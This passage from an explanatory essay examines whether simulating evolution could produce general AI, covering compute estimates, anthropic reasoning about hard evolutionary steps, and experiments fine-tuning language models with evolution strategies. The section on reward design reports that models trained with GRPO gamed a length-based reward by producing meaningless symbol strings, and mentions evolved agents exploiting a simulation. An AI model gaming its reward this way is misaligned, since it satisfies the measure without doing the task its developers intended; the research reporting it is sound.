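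|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, with 10 orders of magnitude saved | 10^31 | 6 | 11 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 | 19 | 34 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 20 | 36 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 21 | 37 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 25 | 45 |
| Erdil | 10^45 | 26 | 46 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | 36 | 63 |

Because growth is exponential, a 3,000-fold disagreement between two estimates amounts to only five years at the faster rate. For computers to repeat evolution by mid-century under either estimate, that growth would have to continue for decades, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can.

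One reason is that training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold every year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips doubles each year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% within seven years. The room to lengthen training runs is also running out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could use more chips at once instead, but they would then reach the limit on chips sooner.

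Energy is a harder limit. Today's AI chips perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules, or 25,000 years of Erdil's energy budget for the Earth. Chips will improve, but Landauer's principle applies to them too. At room temperature, and with Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation, even a perfect conventional chip would need 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules. That is 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use at today's rate of about 6 × 10^20 joules a year. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle need less, but nobody has built a large computer that way.

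For comparison, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to train more than 225 models the size of GPT-4 each month. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could perform nearly 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year. At that rate, it would take almost two trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

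Even an unlimited number of chips could not simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, because each generation has to finish before the next one starts, and each moment within a lifetime depends on the one before. To keep to Shulman and Bostrom's schedule, the computer would have to simulate a millisecond of life, about as long as a neuron takes to fire, in a trillionth of a second. A processor running at three billion cycles a second takes about 300 trillionths of a second per cycle. Even if it could simulate a whole millisecond in one cycle, simulating a billion years would take more than 300 years. At 1,000 cycles per millisecond, it would take over 300,000 years. A programmer would therefore have to shorten the lifetimes or use far fewer generations.

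The third premise is thus false if it means repeating what evolution did. It could still be true of a much more efficient search, but then the argument depends on how much computation that search saves. Shulman and Bostrom say that it might need to save up to thirty orders of magnitude, and they don't try to estimate how much of that is achievable. They conclude that supporters of the argument would have to rely instead on the general claim that a problem solved by evolution can't be extremely hard for engineers.

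### The anchor as a forecasting tool

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and kept another 10% for the possibility that transformative AI would take more computation than any of her anchors suggested. She therefore thought there was a 90% chance that about 10^41 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. Her other five anchors had medians between about 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP. They were based on the computation in a human childhood, the size of the genome, and neural networks comparable to the human brain. Epoch AI summarises the resulting forecast as a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

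Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, judges that date to be about twenty years too late. This is itself a forecast, because nobody has yet built the kind of system that Cotra was trying to date. But the article also compares her assumptions with what has happened since 2020. Most of the error came from her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Together with the growth in hardware, this meant that the computation effectively available for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. A later version of the model that uses the new figures gives a date of 2030.

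The evolution anchor had little to do with this mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast barely changes if we drop all the anchors except one based on the human brain and tasks that take hours or days. The article also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure. We can't assume the faster progress applies to evolution, because researchers achieved it in training neural networks by gradient descent. It wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed for an evolutionary search or a simulated world. If it did apply, at 10.7 times a year, 10^41 FLOP would be only 14 years from Grok 4.

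The anchor has been a poor guide to what a given amount of computation can do. Training Grok 4 used about as much computation as Cotra attributes to the world's nematodes in 50 seconds, and training GPT-4 used about two seconds' worth. If artificial systems needed as much computation as evolution did, neither should be able to do more than the first animals with neurons. Cotra herself made this point in 2020 about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II at a professional level. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2026 AI systems could do many tasks that take a person hours, while even a year's computation by the largest data centre would be less than a trillionth of the anchor.

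So 10^41 FLOP is far too high an estimate of the computation needed to build a very capable system if any method is allowed. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had already argued that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than gradient descent. But language models learned from text written by people, so we can't infer from their success how much computation a search would take if it started from a random nerve net.

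## Whether life on Earth shows that intelligence evolves reliably

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation nervous systems performed on one planet, where evolution happened to produce people. It is a fair guide to how much computation evolving a mind takes only if a second Earth would probably produce one too. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the same assumption, because the only support for its second premise, that evolving us was not hard, is the fact that we evolved.

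Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life end up with something like people. In the other, human-level intelligence requires extraordinary luck and evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Planets where it doesn't evolve have no one to observe that, so in both scenarios everyone who asks whether intelligence evolves reliably lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places where observers exist.

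The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If one theory predicts that 1% of planets with civilisations also have animals with sonar, and another predicts 90%, finding sonar on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. This is because we could easily have existed without bats. But intelligence had to evolve here for us to exist, so finding it on Earth favours neither scenario.

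### The cost if many planets are needed

Suppose that a simulated planet, started with the first neurons, produces human-level intelligence with probability p. A programmer who runs one planet after another until one succeeds will need 1/p planets on average:

expected cost = cost of one planet / p

| Chance of success per planet | Expected cost, at 10^41 FLOP per planet |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 10^41 |
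| 1 in 10 | 10^42 |
| 1 in a million | 10^47 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1041 |

A search that reduced the computation needed by 25 orders of magnitude, the largest saving that Shulman and Bostrom mention, would more than make up for odds of one in 10^20 but would make no practical difference to odds of one in 10^1000.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules but can't see into the other rooms, and you learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

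Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers called the reference class. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. Your room number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

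Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails each end up at 50%.

Suppose you start by thinking that easy and hard evolution are equally likely. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, you learn nothing from your own existence and stay at 50%. Under SIA, the easy scenario becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains 10^1000 times as many observers like you. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be 10^976 times as likely.

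SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because it counts only observers who see what we see. Our planet is 4.5 billion years old, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would live on a planet where it took so long. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as one planet in 10^1000.

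Many people reject SIA because it settles such questions almost regardless of the evidence. If you give any probability at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a theory that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". An SIA user would find this absurd theory hard to dismiss.

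Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that calls one random listener if a coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But unlike a person whom God never creates, a listener who gets no call still exists and can notice the silence. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that difference matters.

One problem with SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the coin story, if the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%. If we use SSA with planets that have civilisations as the reference class, we can still learn from what evolved on Earth without being necessary for our existence, and from when the necessary steps happened.

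### Intelligent animals on other branches

Our existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. According to Shulman and Bostrom, octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our last common ancestor with elephants, which can recognise themselves in a mirror, lived about 100 million years ago.

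When separate lineages develop the same ability independently, biologists call it convergent evolution. Its value as evidence is easy to calculate if we assume that the ability appears at a constant rate, with an average wait of β years. The chance of at least one further case in t years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−t/β)

If the average wait is a billion years, the chance of another case within 560 million years is 43%. If the average wait is a trillion years, the chance is 0.06%. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, a second independent case therefore rules out extremely long waits, which a single case in our own ancestry can't do. So getting from a worm's nervous system to complex learning and tool use was probably not extremely hard.

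This evidence has several limits. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. For example, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those animals already had. The animals also share a planet, so unusually favourable geology or a lucky lack of meteor impacts would have helped them all.

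An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If so, we can't infer much about how hard it is to evolve a person from how easy it is to evolve an octopus.

No other living species has human-level intelligence. This would be strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve if each species evolved in isolation, but the first species to develop technology may prevent a second from evolving. Humans have become the dominant tool-users and have caused many extinctions. So even if human-level intelligence evolves easily from crows or elephants, most civilisations might be alone on their planet.

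### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took to produce us is close to the total time Earth is habitable. Because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun, he thought it unlikely that intelligence typically takes about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than any planet has, and that we are one of the rare exceptions. Such exceptions must occur while the planet is still habitable, and are most likely to occur late in that period.

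Carter proposed that our evolution included a small number of hard steps, each with an average wait longer than the habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks in turn by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about successful attempts. In one success, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three took similar times. A lock that takes a million years on average would look the same, because if it opens within the hour, it is about equally likely to open at any minute.

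The dates of hard steps therefore reveal almost nothing about how hard each one was, but they do limit how many there were. If n hard steps all happen within a habitable period T, they divide it on average into n + 1 equal parts, and the last part is the time left over. The chance that at least L years are left is:

P = (1 − L/T)^n

The Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion:

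| Hard steps | Chance of having at least this much time left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 100 | 2 × 10^−10 |

The evolution of intelligence on Earth probably took not many more than a dozen hard steps, and certainly not hundreds. But even a single step could have had odds of one in 10^1000.

A programmer who starts with simple nervous systems can ignore hard steps that came earlier, such as the origin of life. If the last hard step produced human intelligence, the others would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. With seven steps in all, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other six happened in the 600 million years since the first neurons. With four steps, the chance is 36%. Even with seven steps, there is less than a 1% chance that another one happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of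 chimpanzees. The difference between a chimpanzee and a person could therefore include one hard step, but probably not two.

These figures assume that evolution never loses a completed step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, consider catastrophes that undo earlier steps. Hard steps can then happen quickly or in clusters, so there may have been more of them than the usual model suggests.

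### How far the dates support rare intelligence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation. They considered up to four steps: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They dated the first three to about 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago. For each step, they considered average waits from about five minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, up to 10^19 years, and initially treated every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. They then used the dates to update these probabilities, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step has happened.

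| Steps included | Probability of odds above 1%, before using the dates | The same, after using the dates | Probability of odds above 1 in 10^12, after using the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Also complex cells | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

("Odds" means the chance that an Earth-like planet completes all the steps in time.)

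The dates have a large effect because they rule out short waits. A step that took two billion years almost certainly didn't have an average wait of a thousand years. But the dates fit an average wait of 10^12 years about as well as one of 10^19, so the probability of extreme rarity depends on the chosen upper limit. A higher limit would have made intelligence look even rarer, with no new evidence. For the three-step model to give even a 10% probability that a planet's odds are better than one in ten, the limit must be as low as 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable when we know so little about how these steps happened. Under SIA, short waits become likely instead.

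The calculation also does little to show when luck was needed. Three of its four steps happened before there were any neurons. If the origin of life took nearly all the luck, intelligent life would be just as rare in the universe, but evolving a mind from a simulated worm could still be easy.

### Waiting for oxygen

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People usually think these were improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

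A step may also seem unique because other lineages took it but died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from taking it later. For example, once photosynthetic life had filled the air with oxygen, life could probably not have started again in the same way.

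Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to changes in the Earth. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably had enough oxygen for people to live in only for about the last 400 million years. For roughly the first 91% of the Earth's history, then, no human-like species could have lived here, however easily intelligence evolves. Low oxygen is a particular reason for the long delay, and Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of none.

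This weakens Carter's argument, but it doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. Otherwise, intelligence would still have depended on luck, in geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a model in which the last two steps couldn't happen until there was enough oxygen. This made easy evolution more plausible, but odds worse than one in 10^12 still had over 60% of the probability, again with an upper limit of 10^19 years.

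If Mills and colleagues are right, a programmer can avoid some of the delay by giving a simulated world plenty of oxygen from the start. But this would remove at most about a third of the 600 million years since the first neurons.

Astronomers may eventually be able to test both models. Without hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets. The hard-steps model predicts that something makes planets around red dwarfs, stars that last about a trillion years, unsuitable for intelligent life. If those planets were as habitable as ours, the extra time would make intelligent life at least 10,000 times as likely there as here, and we should expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf rather than a star like the Sun.

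### Adjusting the estimate for luck

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online post, applies the objection to estimates of how much computation evolution used. If evolution ran on many planets and produced general intelligence on only a few, the computation on one successful planet understates the difficulty of evolving it. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil, who also made the estimate from sunlight, put the correction at no more than about six orders of magnitude. A correction of up to that size would place the evolution anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. If available computation grew fivefold a year, six orders of magnitude would add almost nine years to the wait for enough of it.

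Erdil used a model by Hanson in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space, after about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation, not six. But Erdil combined the model with the AI researcher John Schulman's point that one long computation is much more useful than many short ones run in parallel.

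The hard-steps model shows why. While success remains unlikely, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to t^n. With six steps, twice as many planets double the chance of success, but twice as much time on one planet multiplies it by 64. Evolution on Earth couldn't take more time, because the Sun is getting hotter, but a simulated sun doesn't have to age. Ahuja and Schmidt don't give Erdil's calculation, but we can estimate how much longer a single run would need to be to overcome odds of one in 10^20:

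| Hard steps | Extra length needed, 10^(20/n) |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 5 million times |
| 6 | about 2,000 times |
| 12 | about 50 times |

These figures are close to Erdil's range. A programmer could also simulate many planets at once and, whenever one completed a hard step, copy its organisms to all the others. This would take about as much total computation as one long run but give results sooner. However, the programmer would have to recognise the step when it happened, and a new type of neuron that will matter only 300 million years later may look like any other mutation.

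The correction is small only if the improbability is spread over several steps. If a single step after the first neurons had odds of one in 10^20, n would be 1 and the correction would be the full 20 orders of magnitude. Extra time also wouldn't help if the first nervous system to evolve usually took over the planet and was usually of a type that can't develop into a human-like brain. The programmer would have to restart the simulation repeatedly from before that point. However, Hanson's figure of one in 10^20 could make the correction too large, because it refers to civilisations that spread through space, and planets with human-level intelligence could be much more common.

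Erdil also argues that a correction may be unnecessary. He suggests that everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, while evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago. Both claims are doubtful. The nervous system of our worm-like ancestor may well have been relevant, and even spacing doesn't prevent the last hard step from being recent. One of the two steps Carter first proposed was the final development of the human brain.

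### What remains possible

The evidence counts against the most extreme versions of both scenarios. Unless something like a lack of oxygen held evolution back, intelligence doesn't usually evolve in a small fraction of the time a planet has. Its evolution on Earth also didn't take hundreds of hard steps, and complex learning probably wasn't extremely hard to evolve once the first nervous systems existed. Shulman describes three possibilities that fit what we know about animals.

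Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm's nervous system, in which case the estimate of 10^41 FLOP needs little or no correction for luck. Alternatively, the worm's nervous system may itself have been a rare piece of luck, because it happened to be of a type that could develop into much larger brains. A programmer might then avoid most of the extra computation by copying that design from living animals, which researchers can dissect and study.

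The remaining possibility is that the step from animals such as crows or chimpanzees to humans was hard. If so, the human brain would be the only living example of that step to copy. An evolutionary search could produce something as clever as a crow and still need an enormous number of further attempts to produce a mind like ours.

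## What evolving neural networks costs on real machines

Estimates of the computation needed to evolve a mind are uncertain by many orders of magnitude when they are based on natural history. Computer experiments give much firmer figures, but for far smaller goals. Most of the recent experiments use evolution strategies to adjust the weights of a neural network.

### One score for a whole network

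Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version of the method. Each generation begins with one network. The program makes N noisy copies of it, tests each copy and calculates the next network:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ R_n × ε_n, summed over the N copies

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and ε_n is the noise for copy n, with one random number for each weight. The copy's weights are θ + σ × ε_n, so σ controls how much the copies differ from the original. R_n is the copy's score after the program subtracts the population's average and divides by the standard deviation. α controls the step length.

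Suppose a network has two weights and the program makes two copies, adding noise (1, −1) to the weights of the first and (−1, 1) to those of the second. If the first copy scores better, the normalised scores are 1 and −1, and the formula adds α to the network's first weight and subtracts α from its second. If only the second weight affected the score, the change to the first is unnecessary, but two tests aren't enough to show this.

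Gradient descent gets much more information than an evolution strategy from the same amount of computation. Calculating a network's response takes about two operations per weight, and working backwards to find how each weight affected the error takes about four more. Gradient descent therefore obtains a separate number for every weight with about as much computation as three tests of the network. In a network with a billion weights, it gets a billion numbers from the computation that would give an evolution strategy three fitness scores.

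Each copy's score mixes the effects of all its random changes, so the estimate gets noisier as the network grows. If the copies are close enough together for fitness to be nearly a straight slope, the result for d weights is:

movement in useless directions / movement in the useful direction ≈ √(d / N)

| Weights | 30 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 180 | 1 |
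| 1 billion | 5,800 | 32 |
| 7 billion | 15,000 | 84 |

To keep the ratio of copies to weights constant, a network with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many copies, and each copy takes ten times as much computation to test. The computation per generation therefore grows with the square of the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis from 2019 that also found quadratic growth. They say researchers had assumed that evolution strategies would be very inefficient on large models.

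### Evolved networks before 2025

Early experiments used tiny networks. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, the method behind Lehman and Stanley's maze robots, and used it to evolve networks that balanced two poles at once on a moving cart, with no information about how fast anything was moving. With a population of 1,000, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average, about a fifth as many as the next best evolutionary method they compared. The finished networks had only a few neurons, and a modern laptop could repeat the search in minutes.

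In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied evolution strategies to simulated robots and Atari games. On 1,440 processor cores, they took ten minutes to evolve a network that made a humanoid robot walk. On 18 cores it took 11 hours, so the total computation was about the same. Processors can share this work easily because each one can regenerate the others' random changes to the network from a short seed and needs to receive only their scores.

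On the Atari games, an hour of the evolution strategy on 720 cores gave results comparable to a day of reinforcement learning. It needed three to ten times as much play, but less computation for each moment of play because it didn't use backpropagation. Qiu and colleagues give the population in these experiments as 10,000, while Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, put it at no more than 1,440. The lower figure is also a core count from the experiments, so the two papers may be counting different things.

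Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber tried a plain genetic algorithm the same year. Each generation had 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. The best 20 became parents, and their offspring were copies with added noise, without crossover. A run used a billion frames of a game and took about an hour on 720 cores, or four hours on one powerful desktop. Over 13 games, the algorithm did roughly as well as the leading reinforcement-learning methods of the time. But on the walking robot, it needed about 15 times as much computation as an evolution strategy and still did slightly worse.

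AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved the learning algorithm instead of the weights. Its candidates were short programs with separate parts for setting up a model, making predictions and learning from mistakes. They started empty, and mutations filled them with elementary operations such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The programs had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart in small images. Good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12. One core could test up to 10,000 programs a second, and at that rate it would take about three years to find a good one by random guessing. Evolution was faster, but the researchers still ran many populations in parallel.

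AutoML-Zero discovered, among other things, a small neural network trained by gradient descent. This supports Clune's idea that a slow outer search can find a fast learner. It also shows how useful gradients are, since the search selected programs that used them even though it could not use them itself.

According to Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies had directly searched at most a few million weights until 2025. A 2017 experiment evolved an image-recognition network of about three million weights and, with a large enough population, came close to the results of gradient descent. In 2024 another group used a genetic algorithm to adjust 9.5 million weights of a language-processing network, but got worse results than with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.

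### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues then used the method to fine-tune, or further train, language models that gradient descent had already trained on text. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and the method adjusted every weight using only 30 copies per generation. The task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and a program can check the answer. For example, 3, 7, 10 and 25 make 72, because 25 × 3 − (10 − 7) = 72.

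They compared the results with those of two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and then makes the better answers more likely. All the methods received the same number of test answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with the best reinforcement-learning run in the third column.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
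|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

(B stands for billion weights.)

In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many test answers. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods for each one.

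Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary code as Qiu and colleagues but another implementation of GRPO, and got a different result. For Llama 1B on Countdown, their evolution strategy reached 15.2%, close to the earlier 16.8%, but GRPO reached 37.6% instead of 14.5%. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight cases, usually by no more than about four percentage points. Much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported therefore probably came from weak reinforcement-learning runs. Still, the evolution strategy worked in both laboratories, which is surprising given that it used only 30 copies to train more than a billion weights.

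Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for giving answers of about the right length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this in their runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the strategy improves the average score of many noisy copies of the model, so an exploit that stops working when the weights change slightly adds little to that average. Averaging does not prevent exploits that work across all the copies, such as the falling towers that Sims evolved.

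### Why so few copies can be enough

The table of noise ratios suggests that 30 copies should be far too few for a network with billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that, during fine-tuning, a network moved 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement, about what our formula gives for seven billion weights. But the irrelevant movement does no harm if it hardly changes fitness.

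What matters is how sharply fitness curves downwards on either side of the current weights. Let c be the curvature in the useful direction and S the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If we choose the best step length, a simple calculation gives:

share of the gain from an exact gradient step ≈ 1 / (1 + S / (c × N))

If a network has a billion weights and fitness curves equally in every direction, each step with 30 copies gains only about 0.000003% of what an exact gradient step would. If only 20 directions are curved and the rest are flat, it gains 60%. The number of weights matters only through the number of curved directions, where a mistake lowers fitness.

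Nobody has to know which directions these are. Qiu and colleagues suggest that trained language models may have few of them, because earlier work found that adjusting a model in a small number of directions was often enough to fine-tune it.

The size of the noise matters as well as the number of copies. A noise vector has a typical length of σ × √d, so σ has to shrink as the network grows to keep the copies near the original. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient, provided that fitness is smooth near the current weights. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even for some simple smooth functions. On a very large network, an evolution strategy with small enough noise therefore mostly estimates the slope that gradient descent would calculate. It works even where no gradient is available, such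 as when only the final answer gets a score, but it is no better than gradient descent at crossing valleys in the fitness landscape.

Experiments with different population sizes fit the idea that the number of weights doesn't determine how large the population must be. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with a population of 8 or 16 copies, but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. If the population had to grow in proportion to the network, the largest model would have needed six times as many copies as the smallest.

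Some failures of small populations may have a simpler cause, which is the way scores are normalised. With two copies, the normalised scores are always 1 and −1 unless the copies tie, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty. A tie provides no information for that generation. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that this normalisation can make training with two copies fail even when the model is capable enough to learn the task. They don't claim that two copies are always enough.

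*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues, by contrast, that searching all of a language model's weights directly is ineffective and unstable, and that the search must be limited to a much smaller space containing the directions relevant to the task. The claim that direct search is ineffective is hard to reconcile with the Countdown results. The claim that it is unstable is more plausible, because moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect one task may still affect another.

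### What the model loses and keeps

Abdi and colleagues looked for such damage by fine-tuning Qwen 1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The evolution strategy nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 generations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

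After 500 generations, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. It changed most of the weights, as we would expect from a method that adds noise to every weight, while GRPO left around 95% of them practically unchanged. The experiment covered only one model and one older skill, and Abdi and colleagues note that a population larger than the 30 they used would have reduced the noise.

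Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found less forgetting with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning in *Beyond the Best Guess*. They fine-tuned a mathematical model with seven billion weights by each method and compared the two versions on three sets of maths problems. The evolved version solved 84 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 24 that the original had solved. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 52 that the original had failed, and failed 106 that it had solved.

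The two findings may be compatible, because Hayes and colleagues trained on maths and counted losses in maths, while Abdi and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles and measured a loss in an unrelated skill. Hayes and colleagues belong to the same company laboratory as most of the people who introduced the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

The main finding of Hayes and colleagues is that evolved models can give a wider range of answers than models trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every problem. The first does better with one attempt per problem, but with ten attempts it still solves 50%, while the second solves more than 99%. They report that reinforcement learning makes a model more like the first. Evolved models usually overtook those trained by reinforcement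 learning at about two attempts per problem and stayed ahead with more, and this held for models with up to 32 billion weights. A wider range of answers is useful when a program can check them and keep the right one.

### Cheaper noise

A weight matrix in a large network might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Adding noise to one copy then takes 16.8 million random numbers, and the processor has to handle a different matrix for every copy. On a modern graphics processor (GPU), moving these numbers takes much longer than the arithmetic.

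EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced in November 2025, builds the noise from two thin matrices:

E = (1/√r) × A × B^T

A and B each have 4,096 rows and r columns, and B^T is B with its rows and columns swapped. When r = 1, A and B are two lists of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives the full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the program stores 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 2,048 times fewer.

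The program multiplies the inputs for all the copies by the shared original weights in one efficient operation, then adds a correction for each copy, so it never writes out the full noise matrix. For a matrix of this size, the correction adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. In tests with large populations, EGGROLL was about 100 times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the network without noise.

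Each copy's noise follows a very restricted pattern, but with at least 4,096 copies, the combined update can change the matrix in any way. Starting from random weights on 16 games and control tasks, EGGROLL did about as well as an ordinary evolution strategy on seven, better on seven and worse on two.

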